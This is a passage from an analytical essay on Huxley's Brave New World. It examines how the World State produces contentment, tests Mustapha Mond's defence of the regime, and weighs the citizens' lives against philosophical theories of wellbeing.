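# Brave New World: is a contented dystopia a catastrophe or a defensible trade?

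## How does the World State keep its people content?

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is an English novel about a peaceful, rich and stable future society whose people like living in it. It is set in A.F. 632, which is 2540 in our calendar. The A.F. calendar starts with Henry Ford's Model T, which an editor's note in an annotated text of *Brave New World* (2014) dates to 1908. A single government, the World State, rules the planet through ten World Controllers. War, poverty and most disease are gone, along with parents, marriage, Christianity and the study of history. The state breeds its citizens in bottles for the jobs they will do.

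Most readers feel that something has gone badly wrong in the World State, but they disagree about what it is, and a few think it no worse than our own world. In her introduction to *Brave New World*, the novelist Margaret Atwood (2007) calls it "either a perfect-world utopia or its nasty opposite, a dystopia", depending on one's point of view. Such a place can be called a contented dystopia, a society that outsiders judge very bad but most of its members like. To judge it fairly, we need to know something about where the contentment comes from.

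Bernard Marx, a London psychologist who feels like an outsider because he is too short for his class, takes Lenina Crowne, a cheerful woman who works with embryos, on holiday to a Savage Reservation in New Mexico. There they meet John, whom Londoners will call the Savage. His mother, Linda, came from London as a tourist more than twenty years before, got lost in the mountains and gave birth to him among people who despised her. He has grown up on pueblo religion and one volume of Shakespeare. Bernard brings mother and son to London, where the Director who was about to exile him to Iceland is exposed as John's father and ruined. Fashionable people treat John as a curiosity, and he comes to loathe the place. He loves Lenina but drives her away when she offers herself to him. Linda drugs herself to death, and John tries to stop a crowd of workers from collecting their ration of the same drug.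 The police bring him, Bernard and Bernard's friend Helmholtz Watson before Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who defends his society in a long argument. Mond sends Bernard and Helmholtz to live on islands. John retreats to an abandoned lighthouse, where sightseers besiege him, and he hangs himself.

### In the bottle

No woman in the World State gives birth. In the opening chapter, the Director shows students round the Central London Hatchery and Conditioning Centre, where technicians fertilise eggs in glass and move the embryos into bottles. The bottles travel along a conveyor at eight metres a day for 267 days until "decanting", the novel's word for birth. Each embryo already belongs to one of five castes, which run from Alphas, who hold the responsible posts, down through Betas, Gammas and Deltas to Epsilons, whose work needs almost no thought.

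An Alpha or Beta egg becomes one person, but eggs for the three lower castes go through Bokanovsky's Process, a kind of cloning. Technicians expose the egg to eight minutes of hard X-rays, chill it two days later, and then dose it with alcohol. Each shock checks its growth, and the egg responds by budding. One egg yields between eight and 96 identical embryos, and 72 is considered a good average. Another technique ripens at least 150 eggs from a single ovary within two years. At 72 embryos per egg, that makes nearly 11,000 brothers and sisters of about the same age. The Director calls the process a major instrument of social stability, since one egg can staff a small factory. In chapter 11, John visits a factory where 83 identical Deltas work the cold presses and 56 identical Gammas work the turning machines. The foundry has 107 Epsilons, more than one egg could supply. The manager assures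 John that they hardly ever have trouble with the workers, but the visit sickens him and he retches behind some laurels.

The work of making people content starts while they are still embryos in bottles. One method is to limit the embryo's future abilities. Technicians slow the pump that circulates its artificial blood, which starves it of oxygen, and the lower the caste, the less oxygen it gets. The shortage damages the brain first and then the skeleton. At 70 per cent of the normal supply the embryo becomes a dwarf, and below that an eyeless creature of no use to anyone. Linda later recalls that workers also gave Delta and Epsilon embryos alcohol to keep them "small and backward".

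Another method shapes what people will enjoy. Embryos bound for mines and steelworks in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels, and they receive hard X-rays in the cool ones, so they come out with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will have to make repairs in mid-air, get a double flow of blood when their bottles are upside down and half rations when they are upright, so they end up happy only when standing on their heads. All conditioning, the Director tells his students, aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny". Conditioning covers everything the state does to bodies, habits and desires, before and after birth, to make people want the life it has assigned them.

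The difference between these methods matters for any verdict on the World State. Heat training changes what a worker likes but leaves his mind alone, whereas oxygen shortage damages the mind that might have wanted something else. The damage is not total. In the fourth chapter, an Epsilon liftman reaches the sunlit roof and cries out its name in a voice of rapture. Then a loudspeaker orders him down to the eighteenth floor, and he sinks back into what Huxley calls "his own habitual stupor".

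### In the nursery

Once babies are decanted, the staff begin conditioning their reflexes. Nurses set a group of eight-month-old Delta twins on the floor in front of bowls of roses and bright picture books, and the babies crawl towards them, squealing with pleasure. Once they are holding the petals and pages, the head nurse presses a lever that sets off an explosion, a siren and alarm bells. A second lever sends a mild electric shock through the floor. When the nurses hold out the flowers and books again, the babies shrink away howling. After two hundred repetitions, the hatred will be permanent.

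The World State conditions Deltas to hate books because reading wastes the Community's time and might undo some of their conditioning. It conditions them to hate flowers for economic reasons. About a century earlier, the planners had taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay for transport to get there. They paid for the transport but bought nothing else, because primroses are free. The planners now teach them to hate the country but love country sports, which require both transport and elaborate equipment.

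Shocks are too crude to teach finer distinctions, so the state also uses hypnopaedia, or sleep-teaching, through speakers under the children's pillows. Early experimenters tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite at breakfast that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but burst into tears when asked which river was the longest. Moral teaching works better because the child does not have to understand it. The Director says moral education "ought never, in any circumstances, to be rational". Sleeping Beta children hear that Alphas work too hard, that Gammas are stupid and Epsilons worse, and that it is nice to be a Beta. The lesson is repeated 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. The other castes are equally satisfied. Henry Foster, a Hatchery technician, tells Lenina that if she were an Epsilon, her conditioning would have made her just as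 thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha.

Adults still repeat the slogans they were taught in their sleep as children, and Bernard, a specialist in sleep-teaching, can often say how many times they heard a phrase. "Every one belongs to every one else" is played a hundred times a night, three nights a week, for four years, or 62,400 times in all. Lenina and Henry heard "Everybody's happy now" 150 times a night for twelve years, or well over 600,000 times.

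Children also learn not to fear death. From eighteen months, they spend two mornings a week in a Hospital for the Dying, which has the best toys, and they get chocolate cream on days when someone dies.

### In adult life

The World State also manages the situations in which strong feelings arise. In the third chapter, Mond tells the students that feeling builds up when something stands between a desire and its satisfaction, like water under pressure in a pipe. A single hole releases a powerful jet, while twenty holes release only feeble ones. The state has therefore abolished the bonds that concentrate feeling on a few people. Nurses raise children in state centres, "mother" is an obscenity, and "father" is a rude joke.

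The World State treats sexual fidelity as bad form. In a changing-room conversation, Lenina's friend Fanny is shocked that Lenina has seen nobody but Henry for four months, and warns her that the Director objects to anything "intense or long-drawn". Lenina admits that she has not felt keen on promiscuity lately, but reluctantly promises to make the effort. Where Conditioning falls short in this scene, her friend's disapproval and her fear of the Director's are enough to make her conform, without any police.

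The World State also uses contraceptive drill, three times a week from age twelve to seventeen, to prevent accidental pregnancies. From twenty-one, women must take a course of hormones called a Pregnancy Substitute. Medical treatment keeps people youthful until about sixty, when most of them die quickly.

The World State organizes leisure so that people have little opportunity for doubt. Eton's library stocks only reference books because the school discourages solitary amusements. Every other Thursday, Bernard attends a Solidarity Service, where twelve people share drugged ice cream, sing until they feel themselves melting into one being, and finish with an orgy. Another member, Fifi Bradlaugh, comes away radiant and at peace, but Bernard feels nothing and lies about it.

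People who still feel distress despite all this can take soma, a drug that the state supplies and that leaves no hangover. The government put 2,000 pharmacologists and biochemists to work on it, and it was on the market six years later. Factory workers queue for their ration at the end of the shift, four half-gramme tablets on most days and six on Saturdays. Half a gramme lets Lenina sit smiling through an official's dull speech. After a day among the old and the sick of the Reservation, she takes three grammes, enough for at least eighteen hours of oblivion.

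Soma is dangerous in large doses. Linda, back in London, takes as much as twenty grammes a day, and her doctor expects it to paralyse her breathing within a month or two. He lets her have it anyway because she has no serious work to do, and explains that people who do cannot take soma holidays whenever they like.

### Who falls outside

The Controllers are exempt from some of the rules they impose. Mond is rumoured to keep Bibles and poetry in his safe. In chapter 12 he bans a biology paper whose view of life's purpose he thinks is "quite possibly true", and he considers sending its author to a marine station on St Helena.

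Misfits are usually exiled to islands, and the ones Huxley shows come from the top caste. Helmholtz, who writes slogans for a living, feels he has something important to say but doesn't know what it is. The Director tells Bernard that Alphas do not have to be infantile in their feelings, and that this is why they have a duty to try to be. The state needs some people who can handle emergencies, so it cannot dull them as it dulls Epsilons, and now and then one of them starts to think. Atwood describes the island exile as a gentle punishment, a sort of university where like-minded people can talk without disturbing anyone.

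The people of the Reservations have never been Conditioned. About 60,000 of them live on the one in New Mexico, which covers 560,000 square kilometres inside a 60,000-volt fence. They have marriage, families, gods, infectious disease and old age. Schoolchildren learn that a reservation is a place too poor to be worth the expense of civilising.

Linda's conditioning suited her to London but made her miserable when she was stranded in the pueblo. She had never learned to mend clothes, because she was taught to throw them away. She slept with other women's husbands, which was good manners in London, and the wives whipped her. Her contentment had depended on her surroundings as well as her conditioning.

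### Three ways to judge Lenina's life

Philosophers have three main families of theory about what makes a life good for the person living it. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theory, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

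A hedonist would add up Lenina's golf, dancing and evenings on soma, then subtract her panic when Bernard makes her look at the sea at night, her sobbing at a ritual whipping in the pueblo, and her misery over John. A desire theorist would ask whether she gets what she wants. She wants new clothes, games, company and men, and she gets them, with John as the main exception. But one evening she did not much want to be promiscuous and persuaded herself to be, which a desire theorist would also consider. An objective-list theorist would look for things that Lenina might never mention. She knows no history and has read no literature. She has a kind friend in Fanny, but nothing in her upbringing has prepared her for falling in love, and when she does, she takes soma.

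### Why this is a harder case than *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

Atwood compares the novel with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), whose rulers govern through surveillance, fear and torture, and calls Huxley's version a "different and softer form of totalitarianism". Orwell's hero, Winston Smith, is cold, frightened and badly fed, and he hates the regime until its torturers break him. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all condemn that society, for different reasons. They may well disagree about the World State, because pleasure there is plentiful and most people get what they want.

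Almost nobody inside the World State complains, and the few complaints are hard to use as evidence. Bernard resents being short at least as much as he resents the regime, and he comes to rather like the world when John's fame makes him popular. Helmholtz cannot say what he lacks. John grew up elsewhere, so a defender of the World State can reply that he judges it by foreign tastes. The contented majority's testimony is also hard to use. When Bernard asks Lenina whether she wishes she were free, she answers that she is free "to have the most wonderful time" and that "everybody's happy nowadays". He laughs and tells her that children start being taught that sentence at five.

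## What is Mustapha Mond's defence, and does it survive inside the story?

Mustapha Mond can give reasons for the World State, whereas Lenina can only defend it by repeating a slogan. He was once a good physicist, and he has read Shakespeare and the Bible, which he forbids to almost everyone else. He makes his case in chapters 16 and 17 of Huxley's novel, at a hearing that Helmholtz finds more like a coffee party than a trial. John the Savage tells Mond that he does not like civilization, and Mond explains why he thinks it is worth what people give up for it.

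### The argument in order

Mond digresses and jokes, and some of his reasons come much earlier, in the lecture he gives to students in chapter 3. Put in order, his case runs like this:

1. People in the World State are happy: "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".
2. The lower castes are the happiest. When the Savage asks about the people at the bottom, Mond answers that they are "happier than above".
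3. Nobody stays happy without stability, "the primal and the ultimate need".
4. Free societies destroyed that stability. After the Nine Years' War, the world had "a choice between World Control and destruction".
5. Stability depends on castes, because a society of Alphas "couldn't fail to be unstable and miserable".
6. Art, science and religion threaten stability. Science, for example, has to be kept "most carefully chained and muzzled".
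7. Outsiders have no neutral standard by which to condemn all this, since "you've got to stick to one set of postulates".
8. The losses are therefore a fair price: "Happiness has got to be paid for."

Mond makes three arguments. He claims that life in the World State is happy, that its rulers could not allow people Shakespeare, physics or God without putting that happiness at risk, and that outside critics are wrong to judge that society by standards other than its own. Any of these arguments could fail while the others stand.

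### Do people never want what they can't get?

The scene just before the debate tests Mond's claim about happiness. At the hospital where his mother has died, the Savage throws the soma ration for a crowd of Deltas out of the window and shouts that they are free. They attack him. Police in gas masks pump soma vapour into the room and squirt anaesthetic from water pistols, while a machine plays Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech Number Two (Medium Strength). Two minutes later the Deltas are weeping, kissing and hugging one another, and the police hand out fresh pills.

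Mond could fairly call this a success, since few governments can end a riot in two minutes and leave the rioters fond of each other. But a government that keeps numbered anti-riot speeches in different strengths must expect riots. As soon as the soma ration stops, the Deltas do want something they can't get. Mond also relies on exile for the people soma doesn't settle. He says it is lucky that there are so many islands, because otherwise he supposes he would have to put the misfits "in the lethal chamber".

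None of this refutes Mond if he means that most people are content most of the time, but it does show that conditioning is not enough without drugs, police and exile.

His evidence that the lower castes are happiest is thinner. He says they like their work because it is light and childishly simple. After seven and a half hours of it a day they have soma, games, sex and the feelies, films that the audience can feel as well as see, and he asks, "What more can they ask for?" He compares them with Bernard and Helmholtz, who are probably two of the least happy Alphas in London. Whether this kind of contentment makes a life good is a separate question, which Mond treats as settled.

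### What the war justifies

The Nine Years' War began in A.F. 141, or 2049 in our calendar. Mond's account in chapter 3 includes poison gas, infected water supplies, 14,000 aeroplanes advancing in formation, anthrax bombs falling on Berlin and Paris, and the economic collapse that came with the war. He also says that machines allowed the world's population to double from one thousand million to two thousand million in 150 years, and that if they stopped, a thousand million people would starve within 150 weeks. This is the most humane part of his case because it appeals to saving a very large number of lives.

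But a single world government is enough to end war between nations. To justify castes and Conditioning as well, Mond has to show that free people would wreck that government from within. In chapter 16 he suggests that the survivors agreed with him: "People were ready to have even their appetites controlled then."

Mond's own lecture in chapter 3 shows that a great many people rejected the bargain he defends when the Controllers first offered it. After the war, the Controllers compelled every man, woman and child to consume a fixed amount each year, for the sake of industry. People responded with "conscientious objection on an enormous scale" and went back to nature and to books. Machine guns killed 800 "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green in London, and poison gas killed 2,000 "culture fans" in the British Museum Massacre. Only then did the Controllers decide that force was no good and turn to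 the slower methods of the Hatchery and the nursery, which they used to raise later generations to accept the bargain.

**Science.** Mond asks what use truth or beauty is when anthrax bombs are going off all around you. That is a good reason to control weapons research, but the World State restricts nearly all science. Mond compares its official science to a cookery book that nobody may question, with recipes that nobody may add to without the head cook's permission. He also holds back thousands of plans for saving labour, which are unlikely to kill anyone, and his reason is simply that "We don't want to change."

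**Art.** Mond tells Helmholtz that "you can't make tragedies without social instability", meaning that a calm society will never produce a new *Othello*. This is plausible, since Helmholtz has talent and nothing to write about. But to justify a ban, Mond needs the reverse claim, that reading *Othello* would make a calm society unstable. He also says that nobody would understand the play, and if so it can't do much harm. The plot supports the ban better than his argument does. A man steeped in Shakespeare started the riot at the hospital, and Helmholtz, who had laughed at *Romeo and Juliet*, ran in to help him. Mond could say that the ban exists for the few who would understand.

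**Religion.** Mond reads aloud from Cardinal Newman, a nineteenth-century English churchman, and Maine de Biran, a French philosopher. Both thought that people turn to God as they age and lose what they used to enjoy. Mond replies that people in the World State keep their youth and prosperity to the end, so they have no losses to make up for. He thinks that God quite probably exists, but that nowadays he "manifests himself as an absence". This argument shows only that religion is unnecessary. Mond also considers it dangerous, because God would give people a reason for self-denial, and people who deny themselves things stop the wheels of industry. But he also says that the state could synthesise all its food, and that it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. An economy with that much spare capacity could keep running if some people fasted.

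### Cyprus, Ireland and the iceberg

Most of Mond's argument so far is assertion. But when the Savage asks why the state doesn't make everybody an Alpha Double Plus, since it can produce whatever it wants from the bottles, Mond cites an experiment as evidence.

In A.F. 473, 159 years before the story, the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and resettled it with 22,000 specially prepared Alphas. They handed over all the farms and factories and left the settlers to govern themselves. The settlers worked the land badly, went on strike in every factory, and ignored laws and orders. People assigned to a spell of low-grade work schemed to get better jobs, and people with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the remaining 3,000 asked the Controllers to take over again, and they did.

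Mond concludes that the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the water line and one-ninth above. That puts nearly 1,800 million of the world's two thousand million people below it.

Mond undermines this inference himself when he explains why he expected the Cyprus experiment to fail. The state conditions Alphas to make choices and take responsibility, and one of them would "go mad, or start smashing things up" if he had to do Epsilon work. The settlers were therefore people whom the state had designed to find menial work unbearable, so their fights over who should do it show very little about people whom nobody has designed. The pueblo where John grew up has no Epsilons, and its people still hoe their own corn. John tells Mond a story from there about a girl whose suitors had to spend a morning hoeing her garden.

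The settlers were also unusual in that they had no parents or children, knew no history and had never governed anything. The Controllers tested only the extreme case, in which everyone is an Alpha. Huxley mentions no trial with a population that was half Alphas, or with every caste getting its full share of oxygen. Nobody in the World State can check the results, because Mond's government decides which science and history people may know.

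Mond could reasonably reply that ordinary people are more like Alphas than like Epsilons, since they too want interesting jobs and resent dull ones. The settlers on Cyprus seem to have tried taking turns. But we would expect resentment alone to cause squabbling and strikes, which real societies often survive. It doesn't explain why 86 per cent of the population died.

The second experiment Mond cites is about leisure. More than a century and a half before the story, the state put all of Ireland on a four-hour working day. The result was unrest and a large increase in soma use, and Mond concludes that giving workers more free time would be "sheer cruelty".

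But the people in Ireland who got those three and a half extra hours had not been raised to use them. Mond tells the Savage that the state makes people hate solitude and arranges their lives so that they hardly ever have any. It also brings them up to enjoy what the factories sell. The experiment therefore shows at most how people raised this way respond to leisure. To learn whether leisure itself makes people miserable, the Controllers would have had to bring up some children with interests of their own and then give them the extra hours.

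The two experiments also undercut each other. Mond uses Cyprus to argue that the world needs lower castes to do the dull work, and Ireland to argue that it needs the dull work to keep the lower castes happy, so each argument depends on the other. The twentieth-century German philosopher Theodor Adorno (2025), in *Prisms*, saw this in the novel. He argued that poverty used to keep people stupid without anyone planning it, but the World State could abolish scarcity and so has to produce the stupidity on purpose, by giving embryos in the Hatcheries an "artificial slum atmosphere". He took the fact that the state has to manufacture its classes as a sign that it no longer needs them.

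Mond is probably right that existing Epsilons are better off working seven and a half hours a day than four. That is a reason not to shorten their day, but it doesn't justify making more Epsilons.

### "One set of postulates"

Even if the facts don't make the World State necessary, Mond can still argue that its critics have no grounds to complain. He does this when the Savage quotes the scene in *King Lear* where the dying villain Edmund accepts that he deserves his fate. Mond replies that a modern Edmund would be sitting in a comfortable chair with his arm round a girl, chewing sex-hormone gum and watching the feelies. The Savage asks whether this Edmund has been punished too, since his pleasures have degraded him. "Degrade him from what position?" says Mond, who considers Edmund perfect as a happy, hard-working consumer. He concedes that someone with another standard might call Edmund degraded,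 but says you have to stick to one set of postulates, or starting assumptions, just as you can't play Electro-magnetic Golf by the rules of Centrifugal Bumble-puppy.

Mond might only mean that people should judge consistently. That is true, but the Savage already does, judging everything by what he has learned from Shakespeare and the pueblo. Or Mond might mean that no set of postulates is better than any other. In that case the Savage can't condemn the World State, but Mond can't say that it improved on the world before the Nine Years' War either. People then had their own postulates, and by Mond's account they thought that truth was the supreme value. He can only say that the World State does well by its own rules.

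Mond has also already conceded that the World State gives up things of value. Earlier in the debate, the Savage insists that *Othello* is better than the feelies, and Mond replies, "Of course it is", although by the World State's rules the feelies ought to win. He calls giving up high art "the price we have to pay for stability", which implies that the art is worth something, and he says that controlling science "hasn't been very good for truth".

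Mond's best reply is that he only meant that *Othello* is better as art. You can think that a racing bike is a finer machine than a shopping bike and still think that most people are better off with the shopping bike. But he also says that the Controllers have "sacrificed" high art and that he sometimes regrets giving up his own research, which doesn't fit this reply. He seems to believe that art and truth are good, but that they conflict with happiness and safety, which matter more. This view is more sensible than the one about postulates, but it depends heavily on the facts. If people could be safe and happy with *Othello*, he would have no reason to take it away from them.

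Neither Mond nor the Savage gives an argument at this point. The Savage answers with a line from Shakespeare's *Troilus and Cressida*, "value dwells not in particular will", which means that a thing's worth doesn't depend only on somebody wanting it. Mond says this is going rather far, and they move on.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had a similar difficulty when he reviewed the novel (Nicol, 2007, *Brave New World at 75*). He tried hard to believe that the World State would be an improvement on his own world, and sometimes he could think so, but he could never feel it. He suggested that one source of the revulsion is that "we do not value happiness as much as we sometimes think we do". If he was right, we can object to the World State by standards we already hold, since most of us, like Mond, care about several things besides happiness.

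### The right to be unhappy

At the end of the debate, the Savage complains that life in London demands too little of people, and asks whether there isn't something in living dangerously. Mond agrees that there is. He says people need their adrenal glands stimulated, so everyone must take a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenalin and gives the physical benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage replies that he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin.

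"In fact," says Mond, "you're claiming the right to be unhappy." The Savage defiantly accepts this, and Mond spells out what it includes: growing old, ugly and impotent, having syphilis, cancer and typhoid, going hungry, being infested with lice, living in fear of tomorrow, and being tortured by every kind of pain. After a long silence the Savage says, "I claim them all," and Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome.

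Mond wins part of the argument here. Everything the Savage asked for sounded noble, but Mond makes him consider the conditions in which people have usually had such things. The Savage can accept those conditions only for himself. To bring back the old world, he would have to accept typhoid on behalf of everybody, including children. He has also just thrown away a crowd's soma without asking them, which shows little concern for other people's choices.

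The Savage has a point too, although he doesn't put it well. Having a right to something is different from wanting it. A patient who insists on the right to refuse an operation does not want to be ill. Mond's list also mixes risks that someone might choose to take with misfortunes that nobody chooses. People can want to fall in love, knowing that it may end badly, and still want clean drinking water. So the Savage could have claimed the freedom to take his own risks without also claiming the right to catch typhoid, and asked Mond to keep providing medical care.

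Mond also goes back on his "You're welcome". The next morning the Savage asks to go to the islands with Bernard and Helmholtz, and Mond refuses because he wants "to go on with the experiment". Nothing in Mond's defence supports this refusal. Two troublesome men were leaving anyway, and sending a third would have threatened nobody's happiness or safety. Keeping the Savage in England ends in his suicide.

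### Is it a false choice?

Mond presents two packages. One has Shakespeare, God and freedom, along with typhoid and anthrax bombs. The other has health, peace and soma, but nothing from the first. The obvious objection is that he has tied together things that could be separated. Drains and vaccines prevent typhoid, and a society can have both without breeding Epsilons or locking up the Bible. Huxley later regretted giving the Savage only two options.

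Some readers who share Huxley's dislike of the World State blame the people who control its medicine and machines rather than the medicine and machines themselves. The Italian article *"Mirabile mondo nuovo!" Adorno e Horkheimer lettori di Huxley* describes how Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer redirected the novel's satire from technology, progress and modernity to domination.

Other readers have thought that the gains of Mond's world can't be separated from its losses. Nicol quotes a review by Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist, who credited Huxley with seeing that a world without war would also have to give up religion, great art and "the tender and beautiful parts" of ethics. Mond can argue that medicine for two thousand million people depends on industry, which needs steady workers, and that people with strong attachments and large ideas are not steady. He can also argue that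 nobody can pick out the safe discoveries in advance, because the same curiosity can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

Mond can add that the world has already tried the combination his critics want. It had medicine, parliaments, free inquiry and Shakespeare, and it ended in a war fought with anthrax bombs. If a free world had a one in 200 chance each year of a war like that, its chance of avoiding one for five centuries would be only about 8 per cent. A ruler who plans for centuries ahead might well decide that *Othello* isn't worth the risk.

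This is the best case for Mond, and it justifies a world government, control over weapons, and perhaps secrecy about some research, but not teaching babies to hate flowers. Many societies are possible between the old world and his, and he has no evidence about most of them. The Controllers tried an island populated only by Alphas and a country where people worked half-time, but both trials were more than 150 years ago. They no longer look for a better arrangement, because they think any change might be dangerous.

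The islands are some evidence against Mond. He describes them as full of the most interesting people in the world, all with independent ideas, and says he could have carried on with his pure science on one of them. So communities of freethinkers exist within the World State, and nobody mentions a civil war on the islands, though Huxley doesn't say who does the menial work there.

### Administered happiness against dignity

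The literary scholar John Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, reads the debate as a standoff. He thinks Mond is right that the two men start from different postulates. They understand each other completely, but Mond is committed to administered happiness and the Savage to human dignity. In Farrell's view, Huxley could not choose between them either. He hoped science would make people happier but feared it would take away their humanity.

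Farrell also points out that the novel's defenders of dignity are poor spokesmen for it. Huxley seems to have first planned Bernard as the leader of a revolt, but as he revised the manuscript he made Bernard more contemptible and the Savage more neurotic. Helmholtz was spared, but he has the smallest part of the three. Huxley also had some sympathy with Mond's side, and wrote in an essay from the same period that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only way to save humanity from anarchy. Mond gets the best jokes and all the statistics, while his opponent is a young man who whips himself, so the case against Mond may be better than the Savage makes it look.

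Farrell is persuasive about the clash of values but too generous to Mond on the facts. He takes the Cyprus experiment to suggest that war is the natural state of fully developed human beings, but the settlers were products of the Hatchery and far from natural. He also says that the World State seems to preserve as much human quality as it can without destroying happiness, but Mond's experiments were too few and too extreme to show that. Mond and John are also closer in their values than Farrell suggests, because both think *Othello* is better than the feelies. They disagree mostly about how much would have to be given up to keep it.

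If Mond were right about the consequences, a thousand million people would starve so that others could read Shakespeare. It would then be terrible for the Savage to say "I claim them all" on their behalf.

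## Are the people of the World State living good lives?

Mond talks as if contentment and a good life were the same thing. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists would each judge a life by a different standard, and their verdicts depend on whose life they look at. We can see this in three characters, one from the bottom of the World State, one from the middle and one from the top.

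The Epsilon lift operator, who is briefly happy on the Hatchery roof, belongs to the lowest caste. Huxley describes him as small and ape-like, never names him, and gives him less than a page. Lenina vaccinates embryos by day and spends her evenings dancing, playing golf and going out with men. Helmholtz is an Alpha Plus who lectures at the College of Emotional Engineering and writes slogans, radio pieces and scripts for the feelies. He is also a squash champion, and people say he has slept with 640 women in under four years.

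### Adding up pleasure and pain

The World State looks best under hedonism, which counts pleasure as good whatever its source. Nobody in Mond's London goes hungry, fears unemployment or watches a child die. A lift operator in the real London of 1932 did the same dull job as the one in the novel, could lose it at any time, and might go home to a damp room and a sick family. The economist Henry Hazlitt made a similar point in a review that Nicol quotes. He granted, sarcastically, that an ideal state may need a little suffering, but thought the world had probably always had "an oversupply".

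Mond also explains why outsiders find these lives so unappealing, telling the Savage in chapter 16 that "actual happiness always looks pretty squalid in comparison with the over-compensations for misery". This is a good point, since *Othello* is thrilling to watch but would be horrible to live through, and a round of golf is fun to play even if reading about it is dull. Hedonists judge a life by how it feels to the person living it, so a reader's boredom with Lenina's evenings is no evidence that they are bad for her.

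But much in the novel suggests that people are less happy than Mond says. The lift operator wakes on the roof from a "dark annihilating stupor". If the stupor feels like nothing, a hedonist must count it as zero, and if he sleeps eight hours a night, his shift takes up nearly half of his waking life. Mond's claim that Epsilons are happier than Alphas may be true only in the sense that they suffer less. The lift operator would then be better off than a miserable Alpha, but suffering less would not give him a life with much good in it.

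Lenina's life contains far more pleasure, until she falls for John. When he refuses to come to a party where she expected to see him, she feels emptiness, dread and nausea, which the narrator compares to the start of a Violent Passion Surrogate treatment. Fanny recommends other men and soma. Lenina has tried both, but says she still likes him between doses. At work she can't remember whether she has given one embryo its injection against sleeping sickness, and she decides not to risk giving it a second. The narrator adds that a promising young administrator in Africa will die of the disease more than 22 years later, a death that a hedonist also has to count against the World State.

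Soma's effect on the quality of these lives is hard to judge. Needing a drug every day doesn't mean that people are unhappy every day, any more than drinking wine at parties does. Lenina takes two tablets with her coffee before she goes dancing with Henry, and a hedonist would count the extra fun as a gain. The eighteen hours she loses after visiting the Reservation are harder to count that way, because if oblivion feels like nothing, the drug removed her pain by taking away most of a day's experience.

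Bernard is the clearest case of the World State failing to make someone happy. He is eight centimetres shorter than the standard Alpha Plus, and Farrell quotes the novel's description of the "chronic fear of being slighted" that makes him avoid his equals. When he learns in Mond's study that he may be sent to an island, he blames his friends, sobs and grovels until three footmen carry him off to be dosed with soma vapour. But Alphas are a small part of the population, so a hedonist could concede that Mond has failed Bernard and still think that most people in the World State have more pleasure than pain. The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, objects that they are not happy enough.

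Helmholtz's life is difficult to judge. He is restless and frustrated, but he also enjoys being in trouble more than any other character does. After the authorities threaten him over his poem about solitude, Bernard thinks he seems profoundly happy. Farrell also quotes the scene in which the three friends part, where the narrator says they were happy because their sadness was a sign that they loved one another. Mond plans as if pain always made life worse, but some of the pleasure in these scenes depends on it.

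### Pleasure without satisfaction

In *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number*, the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven (2010) defends the principle that governments should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He treats *Brave New World* as a summary of the moral case against that principle, and replies that the citizens of the World State aren't happy.

Veenhoven's reply depends on how he classifies satisfaction. He calls passing satisfaction with a part of life pleasure, and passing satisfaction with the whole of it a peak experience. Lasting satisfaction can also concern one part of life, such as a career, but he reserves the word happiness for lasting satisfaction with one's life as a whole. In these terms, an evening at the feelies is a pleasure, and Fifi Bradlaugh's bliss after the Solidarity Service is a peak experience. Veenhoven thinks "passive consumer slaves" are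 unlikely to be satisfied with their lives as a whole. He says research links that kind of satisfaction to active involvement and meaningful relationships, and links materialism to unhappiness.

Veenhoven's data on existing countries do not support Mond's claim that people have to give up freedom to be happy. People in Britain rated their satisfaction with life at 7.2 out of 10 on average, and fewer than 10 per cent gave a rating below neutral. Average happiness is higher in countries that are rich, free and governed by law, and Veenhoven reports that such features of a society explain 75 per cent of the differences between nations. Other findings are more consistent with Mond's view that people in low-status jobs can be happy. Scores on intelligence tests seem to be unrelated to happiness, and income, education and occupational prestige together explain less than 5 per cent of the differences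 within modern nations, so the idea of a happy lift operator is not absurd.

Veenhoven's findings are hard to use against Mond because his surveys included nobody like the citizens of the World State. He explains the patterns by universal human needs, but the World State starts changing people before they are born. His method would also be less reliable there. He measures happiness by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, and he has found no evidence that the answers measure anything else. But World State citizens are told in their sleep throughout childhood that everybody is happy, so their answers might reflect that conditioning instead.

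Veenhoven has a better argument. He thinks mood evolved as a signal of how well an animal is meeting its needs, so feeling good normally means that things are going well. He uses this to answer the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that happiness can't be the highest value because few people would enter a machine that made them feel perfectly happy. Veenhoven replies that people don't want the signal without the thing it signals. Soma gives the people of the World State only the signal, like a painkiller for someone who keeps walking on a broken ankle. If Veenhoven is right about mood, the Controllers have spoiled their best evidence of whether people are thriving.

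The lift operator may not be able to have this kind of happiness. Veenhoven says that all higher animals can feel good or bad, but that a cat has no idea how it has felt over the past year. To be satisfied with his life, a person has to be able to look back over it, and the Hatchery may not have left the lift operator enough intelligence to do that.

### Mill's higher pleasures

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that hedonists should consider the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) describes Mill's test from *Utilitarianism* (1861). If all or almost all the people who know two pleasures well clearly prefer one, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. Mill thought that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination, the feelings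 and the moral sentiments pass this test when compared with purely physical ones.

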